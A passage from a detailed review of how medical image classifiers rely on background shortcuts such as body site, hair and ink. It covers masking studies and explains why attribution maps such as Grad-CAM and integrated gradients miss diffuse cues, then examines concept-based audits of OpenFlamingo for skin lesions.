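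Unfamiliarity with masked images can explain a poor result when only the lungs are visible, but it is much less likely to explain a good result when they are hidden. When Sourget and colleagues gradually enlarged the mask over the lungs, the AUC for most conditions fell sharply only once the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, it stayed above 0.5 until the mask covered the whole image. This is good evidence that the classifiers used something outside the lungs.

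Some of that information could be medically relevant. The heart stays visible when only the lungs are removed, and an enlarged heart was one of the five conditions. Fluid can also show just outside the outline. The team asked a radiology resident to read 75 pictures across the five versions. In the pictures without lungs, the resident found two of 35 conditions, one of them an enlarged heart. Ordinary medical signs therefore probably don't explain most of the networks' success, but the test was small and had only one reader, and networks can pick up patterns that no radiologist sees.

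The networks trained on X-rays with the lungs hidden did poorly on X-rays from another collection, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on full images. That fits the idea that shortcuts are specific to a dataset. But the test used full images, which these networks had never seen, so the unfamiliar input could also have lowered their AUCs.

The same experiment on photographs of the back of the eye gave a different result. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, largely from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In a collection of 1,345 photographs called Chákṣu, networks trained and tested without the disc had AUCs of 0.58 when the mask followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when it was a box. Networks given the full image had an AUC of 0.68, and those given only the disc had 0.78. The background therefore seems to carry little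 information about glaucoma. However, an earlier glaucoma study by Hemelings and colleagues, which Sourget's team cites, got good results without the disc, so performance without it may depend on the collection or the number of training images.

The eye experiment also showed mask leakage directly. Disc size alone isn't a sign of glaucoma, but when the team enlarged the masks only in the glaucoma pictures, the AUC of the network trained without the disc rose, until the masks became very large. In the same kind of test, the network trained on the disc alone reached an AUC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. A network can therefore appear to diagnose from the disc when it is partly using the size of the opening in the mask.

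### Which part of the background carries the information?

Masking the lesion can show that the background contains information or that a trained classifier uses it, but not what that information is, because a black box over the lesion leaves everything else in the picture. This includes pores, hair, sun damage, a ruler, the dark corners left by a round lens, and the camera's colour balance.

Bissoto and colleagues looked for the source in their follow-up. They went through all 3,466 images by hand and noted seven possible culprits: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. Networks could detect every one of them in ISIC pictures with 90% of the pixels hidden, with AUCs from 0.713 for gel bubbles to 0.979 for patches. So a mask over the lesion doesn't remove these cues. (The figure for patches may be inflated, because lesions photographed with patches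 tended to be on the left of the frame, and the position of the box showed this.)

But each of the seven had only a modest correlation with malignancy. The networks might combine several weak cues into a strong one. Bissoto and colleagues thought the main causes were more likely to be subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see.

Body site may also explain some of the networks' performance, and the HAM10000 counts by Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues give a rough idea of how much it could contribute. If a classifier scored each picture only by the melanoma rate of its site group, using their three groups, its AUC would be 0.54, well short of the 0.71 that the networks reached with the 70% box. The AUC is low because most melanomas and most harmless lesions alike come from the trunk and limbs. Finer divisions, such as scalp, cheek and back, would probably raise it,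 and the ISIC images in the masking study may have a different mix of sites.

Still, body site in this coarse form looks too weak to explain the masking results alone. But it could lead to missed cancers at the rarer sites, and those misses would barely affect an overall AUC. One could check its role directly by training a simple model on only the recorded body site, much as Sourget and colleagues did with birth year, sex and beam direction, and measuring how much a network trained on masked skin adds to it.

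## Why do maps of important pixels miss a cue spread across the image?

Masking can show that a classifier uses the background, but not whether the cue is hair, skin colour or a ruler. Attribution maps seem better suited to identifying the cue, and they have exposed many localised shortcuts. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, maps for a skin classifier highlighted the coloured patches around benign lesions and gave the lesions little weight. The same study left out maps for two sets of digit images because the shortcuts there were properties of the whole image, such as colour, which attribution maps "cannot meaningfully highlight". How far this limitation applies to background skin depends on how each kind of map works.

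### How the maps work

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the picture x with a reference picture x′, usually an all-black one. The method moves from the reference to the picture in small steps. At each step it measures the gradient, meaning how fast the logit z changes when one pixel value changes. Pixel value i then gets the score

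IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂z(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The integral is the average gradient along the path, with α running from 0 at the reference to 1 at the picture. The scores add up to z(x) − z(x′), a property called completeness. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that if the reference has a logit near 0, the scores divide the whole logit among the pixels. In practice, a sum over a limited number of steps replaces the integral. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, used between 64 and 512 steps on mammograms and aimed for totals within 5% of the correct value.

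*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser method of the same name. The last convolutional layer of a network holds a stack of small grids, or channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. One of the networks that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* has 1,024 channels on a 10 by 10 grid for a picture of 320 by 320 pixels, so each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM gives each channel Aₖ a weight wₖ, which is the gradient of the logit with respect to that channel, averaged over the grid. It adds up the weighted channels and sets negative results to zero. The cell in row u and column v gets

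M(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v))

In many networks, only an average over the grid and one weighted sum follow this layer. In those networks, the map's values add up to the logit minus a constant, if negative values are kept. Chapagai and colleagues therefore describe the map as a rearrangement of the score over the grid, not an independent measurement of the decision.

Occlusion requires no gradients. One covers a region R, runs the network again and records how far the logit falls:

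O(R) = z(x) − z(x with R covered)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across the picture to test whether a network identified the object or just used its surroundings. Jaheen instead blurred a window 12.5 mm wide and moved it in 6 mm steps. The scores from these occlusion tests don't have to add up to the logit.

### A large background looks faint

Suppose an image measures 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, and the lesion covers 10% of them. The lesion and the background each add 1 to the logit, with each contribution spread evenly over that region's pixels.

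| Region | Pixels | Added to the logit | Score per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 5,018 | 1 | 0.000199 |
| Background | 45,158 | 1 | 0.000022 |

Each background pixel scores one ninth as much as a lesion pixel. Software usually colours a map relative to its highest values, so the lesion looks bright and the background nearly blank, even though the background supplies half the score. Occlusion has the same problem. Covering a square 32 pixels wide lowers the logit by about 0.20 if the square is on the lesion and 0.02 if it is on the background.

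The effect gets stronger as lesions get smaller. In Jaheen's mammograms the median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast. With the same equal split, a lesion pixel would score about 76 times as much as a background pixel.

Common ways of summarising a map in one number don't correct for this. One checks whether the map's peak falls on the lesion, which it would in this example. Another, which Jaheen used, measures the ratio of the average score per pixel inside the lesion to the average outside it, in bits, where each extra bit doubles the ratio. The example picture would get just over 3 bits, which looks like strong concentration on the lesion. Adding up the scores in each region would reveal the equal split, but only if the auditor thinks to treat the background as one region.

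A map can still highlight a large background if the network uses little else. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* also includes maps for a bird classifier, and for some waterbird pictures these highlight the lake and the wake behind the bird instead of the bird. Dilution matters most when the network uses both the background and the lesion, which is more likely for a reasonably accurate skin classifier.

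### Covering one hairy patch may change nothing

Now suppose a scalp picture has twenty hairy patches, and the network adds 1 to the logit if it detects hair in any of them. Covering one patch leaves nineteen, so the logit stays the same. Every patch gets an occlusion score of 0, even though covering all twenty would lower the logit by 1. The plain gradient is also 0, because a slight change to one patch does not change the logit.

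Integrated gradients does better here. Its path starts from a black picture and passes through faint versions of the scalp, where each patch still affects the output. If the network adds up the hair signal from the twenty patches and caps the total at 1, the cap takes effect after a twentieth of the path, and each patch gets a score of 0.05. The scores correctly add up to 1, but they are easy to overlook because each is small and they are spread over a large area.

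*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features, such as pixels, can't faithfully represent some very simple functions, even ones with only one group of correlated features. Scores for whole groups can, but in practice it is hard to choose the group before knowing what the cue is.

The X-ray studies of race show similar redundancy. Banerjee and colleagues covered the regions that heat maps had marked as important, and their network could still predict race fairly well.

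### Some evidence drops out of the calculation

Grad-CAM's last step removes negative values, so its map can hide a body site that counts against malignancy. In the earlier example of a missed scalp melanoma, suppose the lesion adds 1 to the logit and the scalp subtracts 2.5. The Grad-CAM map for "malignant" would show a bright lesion on a blank background, just as it would if the scalp had contributed nothing. Janizek and colleagues studied a model that makes this a realistic concern.

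If the network has a separate output for "benign", a map of that output might show the scalp. Integrated gradients and occlusion keep the sign of each contribution, but users often discard it. Jaheen scored only the positive part of every map. Chapagai and colleagues did the same with two other attribution methods, LIME and SHAP.

Integrated gradients can also miss evidence because of the reference image. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the pixel's value and its reference value, so a pixel that matches the reference scores 0 however much the network depends on it. If black is 0, white is 1 and the reference is all black, a dark hair pixel with a value of 0.1 gets one eighth of the score of a skin pixel with a value of 0.8 and the same average gradient. A reference with the colour of average skin would fix this for hair but give typical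 skin a score near 0.

Occlusion results also depend on what replaces the covered region. Blurring a window preserves its average colour, so it barely changes a cue such as skin tone.

### A bright lesion can contain background evidence

Grad-CAM highlights the positions in the last convolutional layer that contributed to the prediction, but the information at those positions may have come from elsewhere in the image. Each layer combines information from neighbouring positions, so by the last layer, a cell over the lesion can respond to hair or creases well outside it. If the network uses that response, Grad-CAM highlights the lesion.

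Vision transformers divide a picture into patches that exchange information across the whole image, so evidence from the lesion can also end up in background patches. In *Beyond Classification*, a transformer classified breast ultrasound pictures reliably, yet the patches most similar to its overall summary of the picture could lie outside the lesion. A convolutional network's top-scoring regions tended to be on the lesion. Heat on the background of a transformer's map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the background. Integrated gradients and occlusion avoid this particular problem because they work on the pixels of the original picture.

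A saliency map marks the influential pixels without indicating what they represent, as Hinns and Martens (2025) note in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. This is true even when the scores are correctly placed. A lesion highlighted on the map could reflect its ragged edge, its colour, a tint that the camera gave the whole picture, or the body site, which can show in the lesion's own pigment pattern. Identifying the feature takes a different kind of test, such as the concept ranking of Janizek and colleagues.

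### Tests with planted cues

These arguments use simple invented networks, and a trained network might behave better. Checking this requires a network whose shortcut is already known. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made such networks for *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by adding a cue to the training pictures of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blur over the background. The pictures were hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds. A network counted as relying on a cue if adding it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes switched more than 85% of them to the cue's class.

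The team then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marked only the planted cue. By their rule of thumb, a similarity score of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ranges below cover four attribution methods, including integrated gradients.

| Pictures | Network relies on tag | Network ignores tag | Network relies on blur |
|---|---|---|---|
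| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The maps matched the tag far better than the blur. Background blur is the planted cue most like background skin, so this supports the argument that maps miss diffuse cues. But a bright tag on a map is also weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. The middle column shows that when a tag was present, the maps of networks that ignored it matched the ideal map almost as well as the maps of networks that relied on it, and for dogs there was almost no difference.

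The size of the gap between tag and blur is also uncertain. An appendix gives much higher figures for blur on the hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92, under a differently named measure that the paper doesn't define. The team didn't test Grad-CAM or occlusion.

The researchers also tested a method that checks for a named concept instead of scoring pixels. It detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied these as concepts, but it had trouble with the blur even when they supplied that too.

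In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. For classifiers with a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only the predictions and 3 among those who also saw attribution maps. Warning people about possible shortcuts changed neither median. The median was 2 only among people who had both the warning and the concept method. The maps seem to have made people doubt the classifier more, but not reject it.

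*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compared networks with and without a shortcut and replied that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Such comparisons could help someone choose a method, but a hospital that buys a single classifier usually has no shortcut-free copy to compare it with.

### What theory rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to integrated gradients and SHAP. Both methods are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a reference. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

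Suppose a logit depends only on h, the amount of hair in a picture, with h = 0 in the reference and h = 1 in the picture. In network A, the logit rises from 0 to 1 as h goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at h = 1. Hair gets a score of 0, although removing a little of it would raise the logit. In network B, the logit also rises to 1 at h = 0.5 but stays there. Hair gets a score of 1, although removing a little of it would change nothing. Both scores correctly give the difference in logit between the picture and the reference, but they are misleading about the effect of small changes to the hair in the picture.

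The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses only a feature's attribution score to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to that feature near a given picture, such as "sensitive" and "insensitive". If the class of possible models is flexible enough to include shapes like those of A and B, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing reaches this bound, so no rule for interpreting the score can guarantee better results than guessing. Here, sensitivity and specificity describe how well the test detects reliance on a feature, not how well a model diagnoses cancer. Each is measured on the model in the class for which the test does worst.

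Attribution methods can work better on networks trained on real data than worst-case results imply, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three standard datasets of small images. They then changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attribution scores identified the pixels that mattered most. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, as did the simpler gradient-based methods and LIME. On tabular data such as credit records, the simpler methods sometimes did much better.

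Single pixels are a severe test, because one pixel of a photograph rarely matters and nobody audits a skin classifier one pixel at a time. The theorem also applies to groups of features, but not to Grad-CAM or occlusion, whose scores don't have to add up to the output. It shows that a score near 0 doesn't prove the network ignores a feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to change the feature and rerun the model many times. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false positives and a sensitivity above 90%, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so trying every possible change to 45,000 background pixels is infeasible. Varying one named property, such as hair or body site, takes far fewer runs.

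### Two tests on medical networks

Two studies from 2026 examined maps of important pixels from networks trained for real diagnostic tasks. Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a map can warn that a chest X-ray classifier has made a mistake. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one US hospital, then evaluated 303,768 decisions per network there, at a second US hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

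For each decision, the team measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence. For flagged findings, the detector's AUC changed by between −0.023 and +0.005, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011. The drop of 0.023 came from the convolutional network in Hanoi. At the training hospital, this network had made slightly more errors when its maps concentrated on the chest, but in Hanoi it made fewer, so the added measure shifted the detector's predictions in the wrong direction.

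Refitting the detector with labels from each hospital improved its detection of missed findings at the new hospitals by up to 0.052, but didn't help it detect false alarms. This is probably because false alarms, like correct flags, usually rest on evidence inside the chest. The study didn't test for diffuse cues, but it gives little support for trusting a prediction because its heatmap highlights a plausible area. It is easy to make the same inference when a heatmap highlights a skin lesion.

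Jaheen studied 1,345 mammogram views with cancer, using three kinds of convolutional network. The peak of the Grad-CAM map hit the cancer in 58% of views of less dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones. Differences in the kinds of cancer accounted for about half or more of the gaps across the three attribution methods, mainly because dense breasts had more calcifications, which the maps located less well. To test how much the networks relied on the lesion, Jaheen filled it in from the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in the score with the drop from filling in similar regions elsewhere. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed the cancer may have accurately reflected what the networks used.

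The study also contains the best evidence here in favour of maps. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the highest-scoring pixels lowered the malignancy score more than removing the lowest-scoring ones, so the maps marked pixels that the networks used.

But a map can pass that test and still fail to show a diffuse cue. In the example where lesion and background each add 1 to the logit, removing the top-scoring tenth of the pixels takes away the lesion and lowers the logit by 1, while removing the lowest-scoring tenth lowers it by about 0.11. The map passes easily even though half the logit comes from the background.

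### Pooling maps over many pictures

Averaging the maps over many images might reveal a weak cue that recurs in every image. Class-averaged Grad-CAM maps have revealed a skin classifier's attention to sun-damaged skin. But simple averaging needs the cue to be in roughly the same place in each image. Two recent methods try to extract more information from the maps.

Hinns and Martens developed segment attribution tables, which pool scores by named object instead of by position. A segmentation program outlines the parts of each picture, such as "person" or "rock". Each part then gets the average score of its pixels:

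āᵢ = (sum of the scores in segment i) / (number of pixels in segment i)

The table ranks the segments by the size of this average, and the tables for many pictures combine into one. In one test, the team trained one network on pictures of actions mostly in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock walls and diving under water, and a second network on data with more varied surroundings. They plotted the most influential segments for three actions in each network, and the person ranked first in only one of the six plots. Segments such as rock and water generally mattered less to the second network.

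This shows that pooled maps can expose reliance on a background, at least when it consists of distinct things that a program can outline and name. A table for skin pictures could have rows for lesion, hair and plain skin. But the ranking uses average scores per pixel, so a cue spread over many pixels is still diluted. In the 224 by 224 example, the lesion would still score nine times as high as the background. The tables also record each segment's total score, which would be equal for the lesion and the background. Positive and negative scores within a segment cancel out, so skin that raises the logit in some places and lowers it in others could look unimportant.

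Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, proposed OSCAR, a method that doesn't depend on how bright the background is. It compares three networks. One is the classifier under audit, and another predicts the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. The third is a baseline trained to diagnose the same disease on data where the attribute and the disease are not associated.

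The method divides every attribution map into the same regions and ranks the regions within each picture by their average score. It takes each region's median rank over all test pictures, giving one list of ranks per network. It then uses linear regression to remove whatever the baseline's list can predict from both the audited classifier's list and the attribute network's list. The result is the correlation between what remains of the two lists. A high value means that the audited classifier gives more importance than the baseline does to the regions that reveal the attribute.

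The team tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. They trained the classifiers they audited on heavily skewed data. In the X-ray data, all but 25 of the 5,000 patients with fluid around the lungs were of one sex, and all but 25 of the 5,000 without it were of the other. The correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 for faces and from 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays, and the correlation for brain scans was 0.89. The correlations fell as the team added more exceptions to the training data, so the measure responds to the strength of the shortcut.

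For faces, the correlation fell until it was clearly negative, which Achara and colleagues take as a sign of a localised cue. For X-rays, it fell towards zero and the contributing regions were scattered over the whole image, which suggests a diffuse cue, perhaps the shadow of breast tissue. The team says this isn't certain. Fluid doesn't collect in the same place in every X-ray, so the baseline's ranks could be unstable.

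OSCAR handles faint cues by ranking regions, but it can't recover evidence that the underlying map has discarded, such as Grad-CAM's negative values. It would also have no ranking to compare if a cue were spread perfectly evenly.

Using the method to audit a skin-lesion classifier would require body-site labels and enough data to train a baseline model on images in which site and diagnosis are unrelated. The method also assumes that the same region of the image shows roughly the same anatomy in every picture. This is nearly true of chest X-rays and cropped faces, but in photographs of skin lesions the upper left corner may show an ear in one picture and a shoulder in the next.

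## What happens to the prediction when only the body site changes?

A direct test for reliance on body site would move a lesion to another part of the body, keep everything else the same and record how the classifier's output changes. The closest to this is the February 2026 study in which Janizek and colleagues reported lower malignancy scores for face and scalp backgrounds. They searched automatically for visual concepts that affect a model's output, then edited images to check some of the findings.

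Their models were not classifiers with a single malignancy logit. They studied OpenFlamingo, an openly released family of large multimodal models, which take pictures and text as input and continue the text. The team gave the model a skin photograph and the words "Based on the image, this lesion is", then recorded the probability it assigned to "malignant" as the continuation. Such models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the score for picture i averages over the L tokens in "malignant":

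Sᵢ = (1/L) Σₜ ln P(tokenₜ | picture i, prompt, earlier tokens)

If the word is a single token, a probability of 0.37 gives a score of −1 and a probability of 0.14 gives −2.

### How visual concept ranking works

The search, called visual concept ranking, takes a set of unlabelled pictures and a long list of words, such as the 20,000 most common English words plus some dermatological terms. It ranks the words by how much each word's concept affects the score.

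It starts with OpenCLIP, a separate model that turns both pictures and words into vectors, so that a picture and a word that describes it point in similar directions. If uᵢ is the vector for picture i and tₖ the vector for word k, the picture's score for that word is the cosine of the angle between them:

yᵢₖ = (uᵢ · tₖ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖tₖ‖)

A photograph of a neck should score higher for "neck" than a photograph of a palm. The list of words can be so long because nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

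The model under audit then processes the same pictures. For each one, the team records the model's activations at the end of the prompt, a list of several thousand numbers. These lists form the rows of a matrix A. Ridge regression finds the weights that best predict the scores for word k from the activations:

wₖ = the w that minimises ‖Aw − yₖ‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. With thousands of activations and only hundreds of pictures, many sets of weights would fit the scores perfectly, so the penalty is used to choose one. The concept vector vₖ is this set of weights scaled to length 1, and it gives a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the word.

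The importance of the word is the average slope of the malignancy score along that direction:

ψₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ) · vₖ

Here aᵢ is the list of activations for picture i, and ∇S(aᵢ) is the gradient, which gives how fast the score changes with each activation. Suppose there are only two activations, with a concept vector for "neck" of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (−1, 0.5). The slope in the "neck" direction is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. Moving the activations by 0.1 in that direction lowers the score by about 0.02, which cuts the probability of "malignant" by about 2%.

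Finally, the team resamples the pictures with replacement (a bootstrap), repeats the whole calculation on each sample and tests whether a word's average importance differs from zero. Testing thousands of words at the usual cut-off of 0.05 would produce many false positives, so a Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of words, giving 0.0000025 for 20,000 words.

The result of this seemingly strict test depends partly on the number of redraws, which the researcher chooses. Suppose a word's importance averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that about one redraw in six gives the opposite sign. The word fails the corrected test with 25 redraws but passes easily with 100. Significance here means that a word's average importance is unlikely to be exactly zero for these pictures, and it is a poor measure of how much the word matters.

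The search took 60 to 90 seconds for 328 DDI pictures on one graphics card, and increasing the number of words from 500 to 20,000 added only eight seconds.

### Tests on drawn shapes

Janizek and colleagues tested whether the importance scores track real effects by drawing simple pictures with eight pairs of opposite features, such as red and green or square and circle. They trained OpenFlamingo-4B on 400 pictures at a time and varied how strongly each feature predicted the label. They measured a feature's true effect as the difference in the model's output between test pictures with and without it. Over 800 measurements (16 features, five strengths of association and ten repeats), the correlation between importance score and true effect was 0.53.

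On that figure, the scores account for about 28% of the variation in the true effects. The two pairs for position in the frame, left/right and top/bottom, lowered the average because neither showed a significant positive correlation. The other six pairs all had correlations above 0.6.

For two of those six, the words the team had expected to matter were not significant, so they switched to words from the top of the ranking, such as "loops" for hollow shapes and "bars" for striped ones. Choosing words after seeing the ranking may make the correlations for these pairs look stronger than they are. An auditor who looked up only "face" and "scalp" could miss a model's reliance on faces and scalps, because the ranking might list it under another word.

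The closest alternative to visual concept ranking is an audit based on MONET, an image-text model for dermatology. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, MONET was trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from PubMed and textbooks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* notes that dermatologists have confirmed that MONET labels concepts in skin images accurately. The audit checks which concepts correlate with a classifier's output. It needs no access to the classifier's internals, so it works on commercial models that visual concept ranking can't examine.

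However, a model's output can correlate with a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs alone, but a hospital marker appears mostly on the pneumonia cases in the auditor's X-rays. The model's output will correlate with the marker, and an auditor relying on that correlation will wrongly report the marker as a shortcut. The same could happen with body site if the facial lesions in the auditor's pictures are mostly harmless.

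Janizek and colleagues set up this situation with drawn shapes. In training, one feature matched the label perfectly, and another appeared in 10% of positive pictures and 90% of negative ones. In the audit pictures, the second, unreliable feature appeared in 80% of positive pictures and 20% of negative ones. Visual concept ranking gave this feature the negative effect expected from the training data in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for a purely correlational method.

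The comparison is less decisive than those percentages suggest. The competing method was a plain correlation between OpenCLIP's word scores and the model's output, which works on the same principle as MONET but isn't MONET itself. The team also counted a negative sign as correct in every run, although a model could have solved the task using only the reliable feature. When the audit pictures resembled the training pictures, the correlational method tracked the true effects slightly better.

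Using gradients also doesn't remove every confounder. If the neck lesions in the audit pictures tend to look harmless, activations that encode a harmless-looking lesion help predict the "neck" score, so the regression may give them weight. The concept vector would then point partly towards harmless lesions, and its importance could be negative even for a model that ignores necks. The 92% result suggests that such mixing was limited for drawn shapes, where the two features occurred together fairly often. Skin is harder to separate into independent features. Rahman and colleagues have since tested concept audits on melanoma classifiers with positive controls.

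### Ink, necks and scalps

Janizek and colleagues first used the method on skin images to explain an odd result. When they added labelled example images to the prompt of OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a smaller model, its performance improved on dark skin and worsened on light skin. Commercial models had shown the same pattern.

"Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) ranked among the words that raised this model's malignancy score. The pictures that scored highest for these words mostly showed blue or purple surgical ink. At least one of the two words was significant for dark skin whether or not the prompt included examples, but for light skin only when it didn't.

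The team tested this by adding four purple dots to generated pictures of plain skin. The dots raised the score for dark skin whether or not the prompt included examples, but for light skin only when it had none. One possible explanation is that ink was distributed differently among the light-skinned and dark-skinned examples. The team doesn't describe directly testing whether the effect differed between skin types, and it could be similar in both even if it was clear in only one. But the result suggests that a multimodal model's use of a shortcut can change with the prompt, so an audit done with one prompt may not apply to another.

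The body-site result came from OpenFlamingo-4B, with labelled examples in the prompt. "Collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair" were among the words that lowered its malignancy score. The pictures that scored highest for "neck" showed faces and necks. For "hair" they showed scalps in particular, so the word was a loose label for what the concept vector tracked. (On chest X-rays, the word "wiring" turned out to stand for pacemaker leads and other medical devices.)

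To check the ranking, the team used Gemini 3, Google's multimodal model, to generate close-up pictures of light skin with no recognisable site. They compared these with pictures of light skin on the face and neck and on the scalp. They made ten versions of each picture, with small rotations, shifts and changes of crop, and averaged the classifier's scores. Both the face and the scalp backgrounds had significantly lower scores than generic skin. The paper shows the size of the drops only in charts and doesn't estimate how many cancers the classifier would miss because of them.

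### Were these identical lesions?

In their discussion, Janizek and colleagues describe the result as lower malignancy predictions for lesions on faces and scalps than for identical lesions on generic skin. But according to the appendix, the generated pictures contained no lesions, even though the sentence the model had to complete was about one.

The experiment can't distinguish a model that always uses body site from one that uses it only when there is no lesion to assess. Suppose one model subtracts 1 from the score for every face, and another does so only if it detects no lesion. They would behave identically on blank skin, but only the first would score a melanoma on the cheek too low.

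The choice of score adds another uncertainty. It measures the probability of "malignant" without comparing it with the probability of "benign", and a background can lower both. In this invented example, the face makes other continuations more likely:

| Background | "Malignant" | "Benign" | Other continuations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic skin | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.20 |
| Face | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −1.61 |

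The score falls by 0.41, but the relative probability of the two diagnoses doesn't change, since "benign" is twice as likely as "malignant" on both backgrounds. The team avoided this problem in the tests on drawn shapes by dividing the probability between the two possible answers, and could have done the same here.

The pictures also differed in more than body site. A picture of a face has eyes, a mouth and perhaps a collar, and it usually shows more of the scene than a close-up of plain skin. The main text describes the face pictures as generated images, but the appendix describes skin patches pasted onto faces. If the team pasted the patches, the face and scalp pictures had seams that the generic ones may have lacked. A wide shot of a back, made the same way, would have been a useful control.

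The statistical test may also overstate the evidence. The team made the ten versions of each picture to increase statistical power, but ten slightly rotated copies of one face carry little more information than one. If the test treated the copies as independent and the scores within each set of ten had a correlation of 0.9, 100 pictures made from ten faces would carry about as much information as 11 independent pictures, and the test statistic would be about three times too large.

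The effect could also come from the labelled examples in the prompt. The prompts with examples contained 12 benign and four malignant DDI pictures. If the facial lesions among them were benign, the model could have learned from them to link faces with benign lesions. Reliance on ink changed with the prompt, so the face experiment needs repeating with several different sets of examples.

The finding is still plausible, because results from the search, which used real photographs with lesions, agree with those from the edited pictures, which showed blank skin. The most natural reading is that OpenFlamingo-4B associates faces and scalps with a lower chance of malignancy, at least on light skin. The size of any effect on its diagnosis of real lesions is unknown.

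It is also unclear how far the result applies to other systems. OpenFlamingo is a small, general-purpose model from 2023. Skin classifiers approved as medical devices have different training data and usually take no prompt, and the leading multimodal models of late 2026 are far more capable. Outsiders can't run visual concept ranking on most commercial systems because it requires the model's gradients, but they can run the experiment with swapped backgrounds, which requires only images and the model's answers.

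The paper argues that attribution maps would struggle to show a cue this diffuse, which is plausible because such maps dilute the signal from large regions. But the team didn't compute any maps for OpenFlamingo, so the study doesn't show that visual concept ranking finds something here that maps miss. The appendix also calls a face in the background irrelevant to diagnosis. Dermatologists would disagree, since most skin conditions are more common on certain parts of the body, as *Improved diagnosis by automated macro- and micro-anatomical region mapping of skin photographs* (2022) points out.

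### The same lesion on different skin

A stronger experiment would place the same real lesion on several body sites. Winkler and colleagues could photograph the same moles with and without ink, but nobody can move a mole from a back to a cheek, so the researcher has to cut the lesion out of its picture and paste it into others. Pasting can itself affect the output. To allow for that, the comparison picture should also be a composite, with the lesion pasted onto a different patch of skin from its original site. For lesion i and new site b, the effect on the logit z is

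Δᵢ(b) = z(lesion i on site b) − z(lesion i on other skin from its own site)

The average change in output over many lesions, with several backgrounds for each site, estimates the effect of the site alone. A negative average for the scalp would mean that scalp backgrounds lower the output, as in the earlier example of the missed scalp melanoma. Repeating the swap on the same backgrounds without a lesion would show whether tests on blank skin, like those of Janizek and colleagues, predict how the output changes when a lesion is present.

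The clinic, camera, framing and skin tone should stay the same so that changing the site doesn't introduce another cue. Even then, a lesion from the back pasted onto a face would keep the back's pigment pattern, and a classifier might respond to the unusual combination instead of the face. Swaps between similar sites, such as the chest and the back, would reduce this problem but provide less evidence about the effect of the face.

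Several teams have come close to this design. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained a standard network on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions from HAM10000. They then took 150 real lesions and replaced the surrounding skin with textured synthetic skin in six tones, from very light to deep brown. The network's label flipped in 19.8% of the 900 combinations. For a given lesion, the predicted probability of melanoma varied by 0.25 on average between the highest and lowest tones. For one harmless lesion, it rose from 0.46 to 0.90 when the background darkened.

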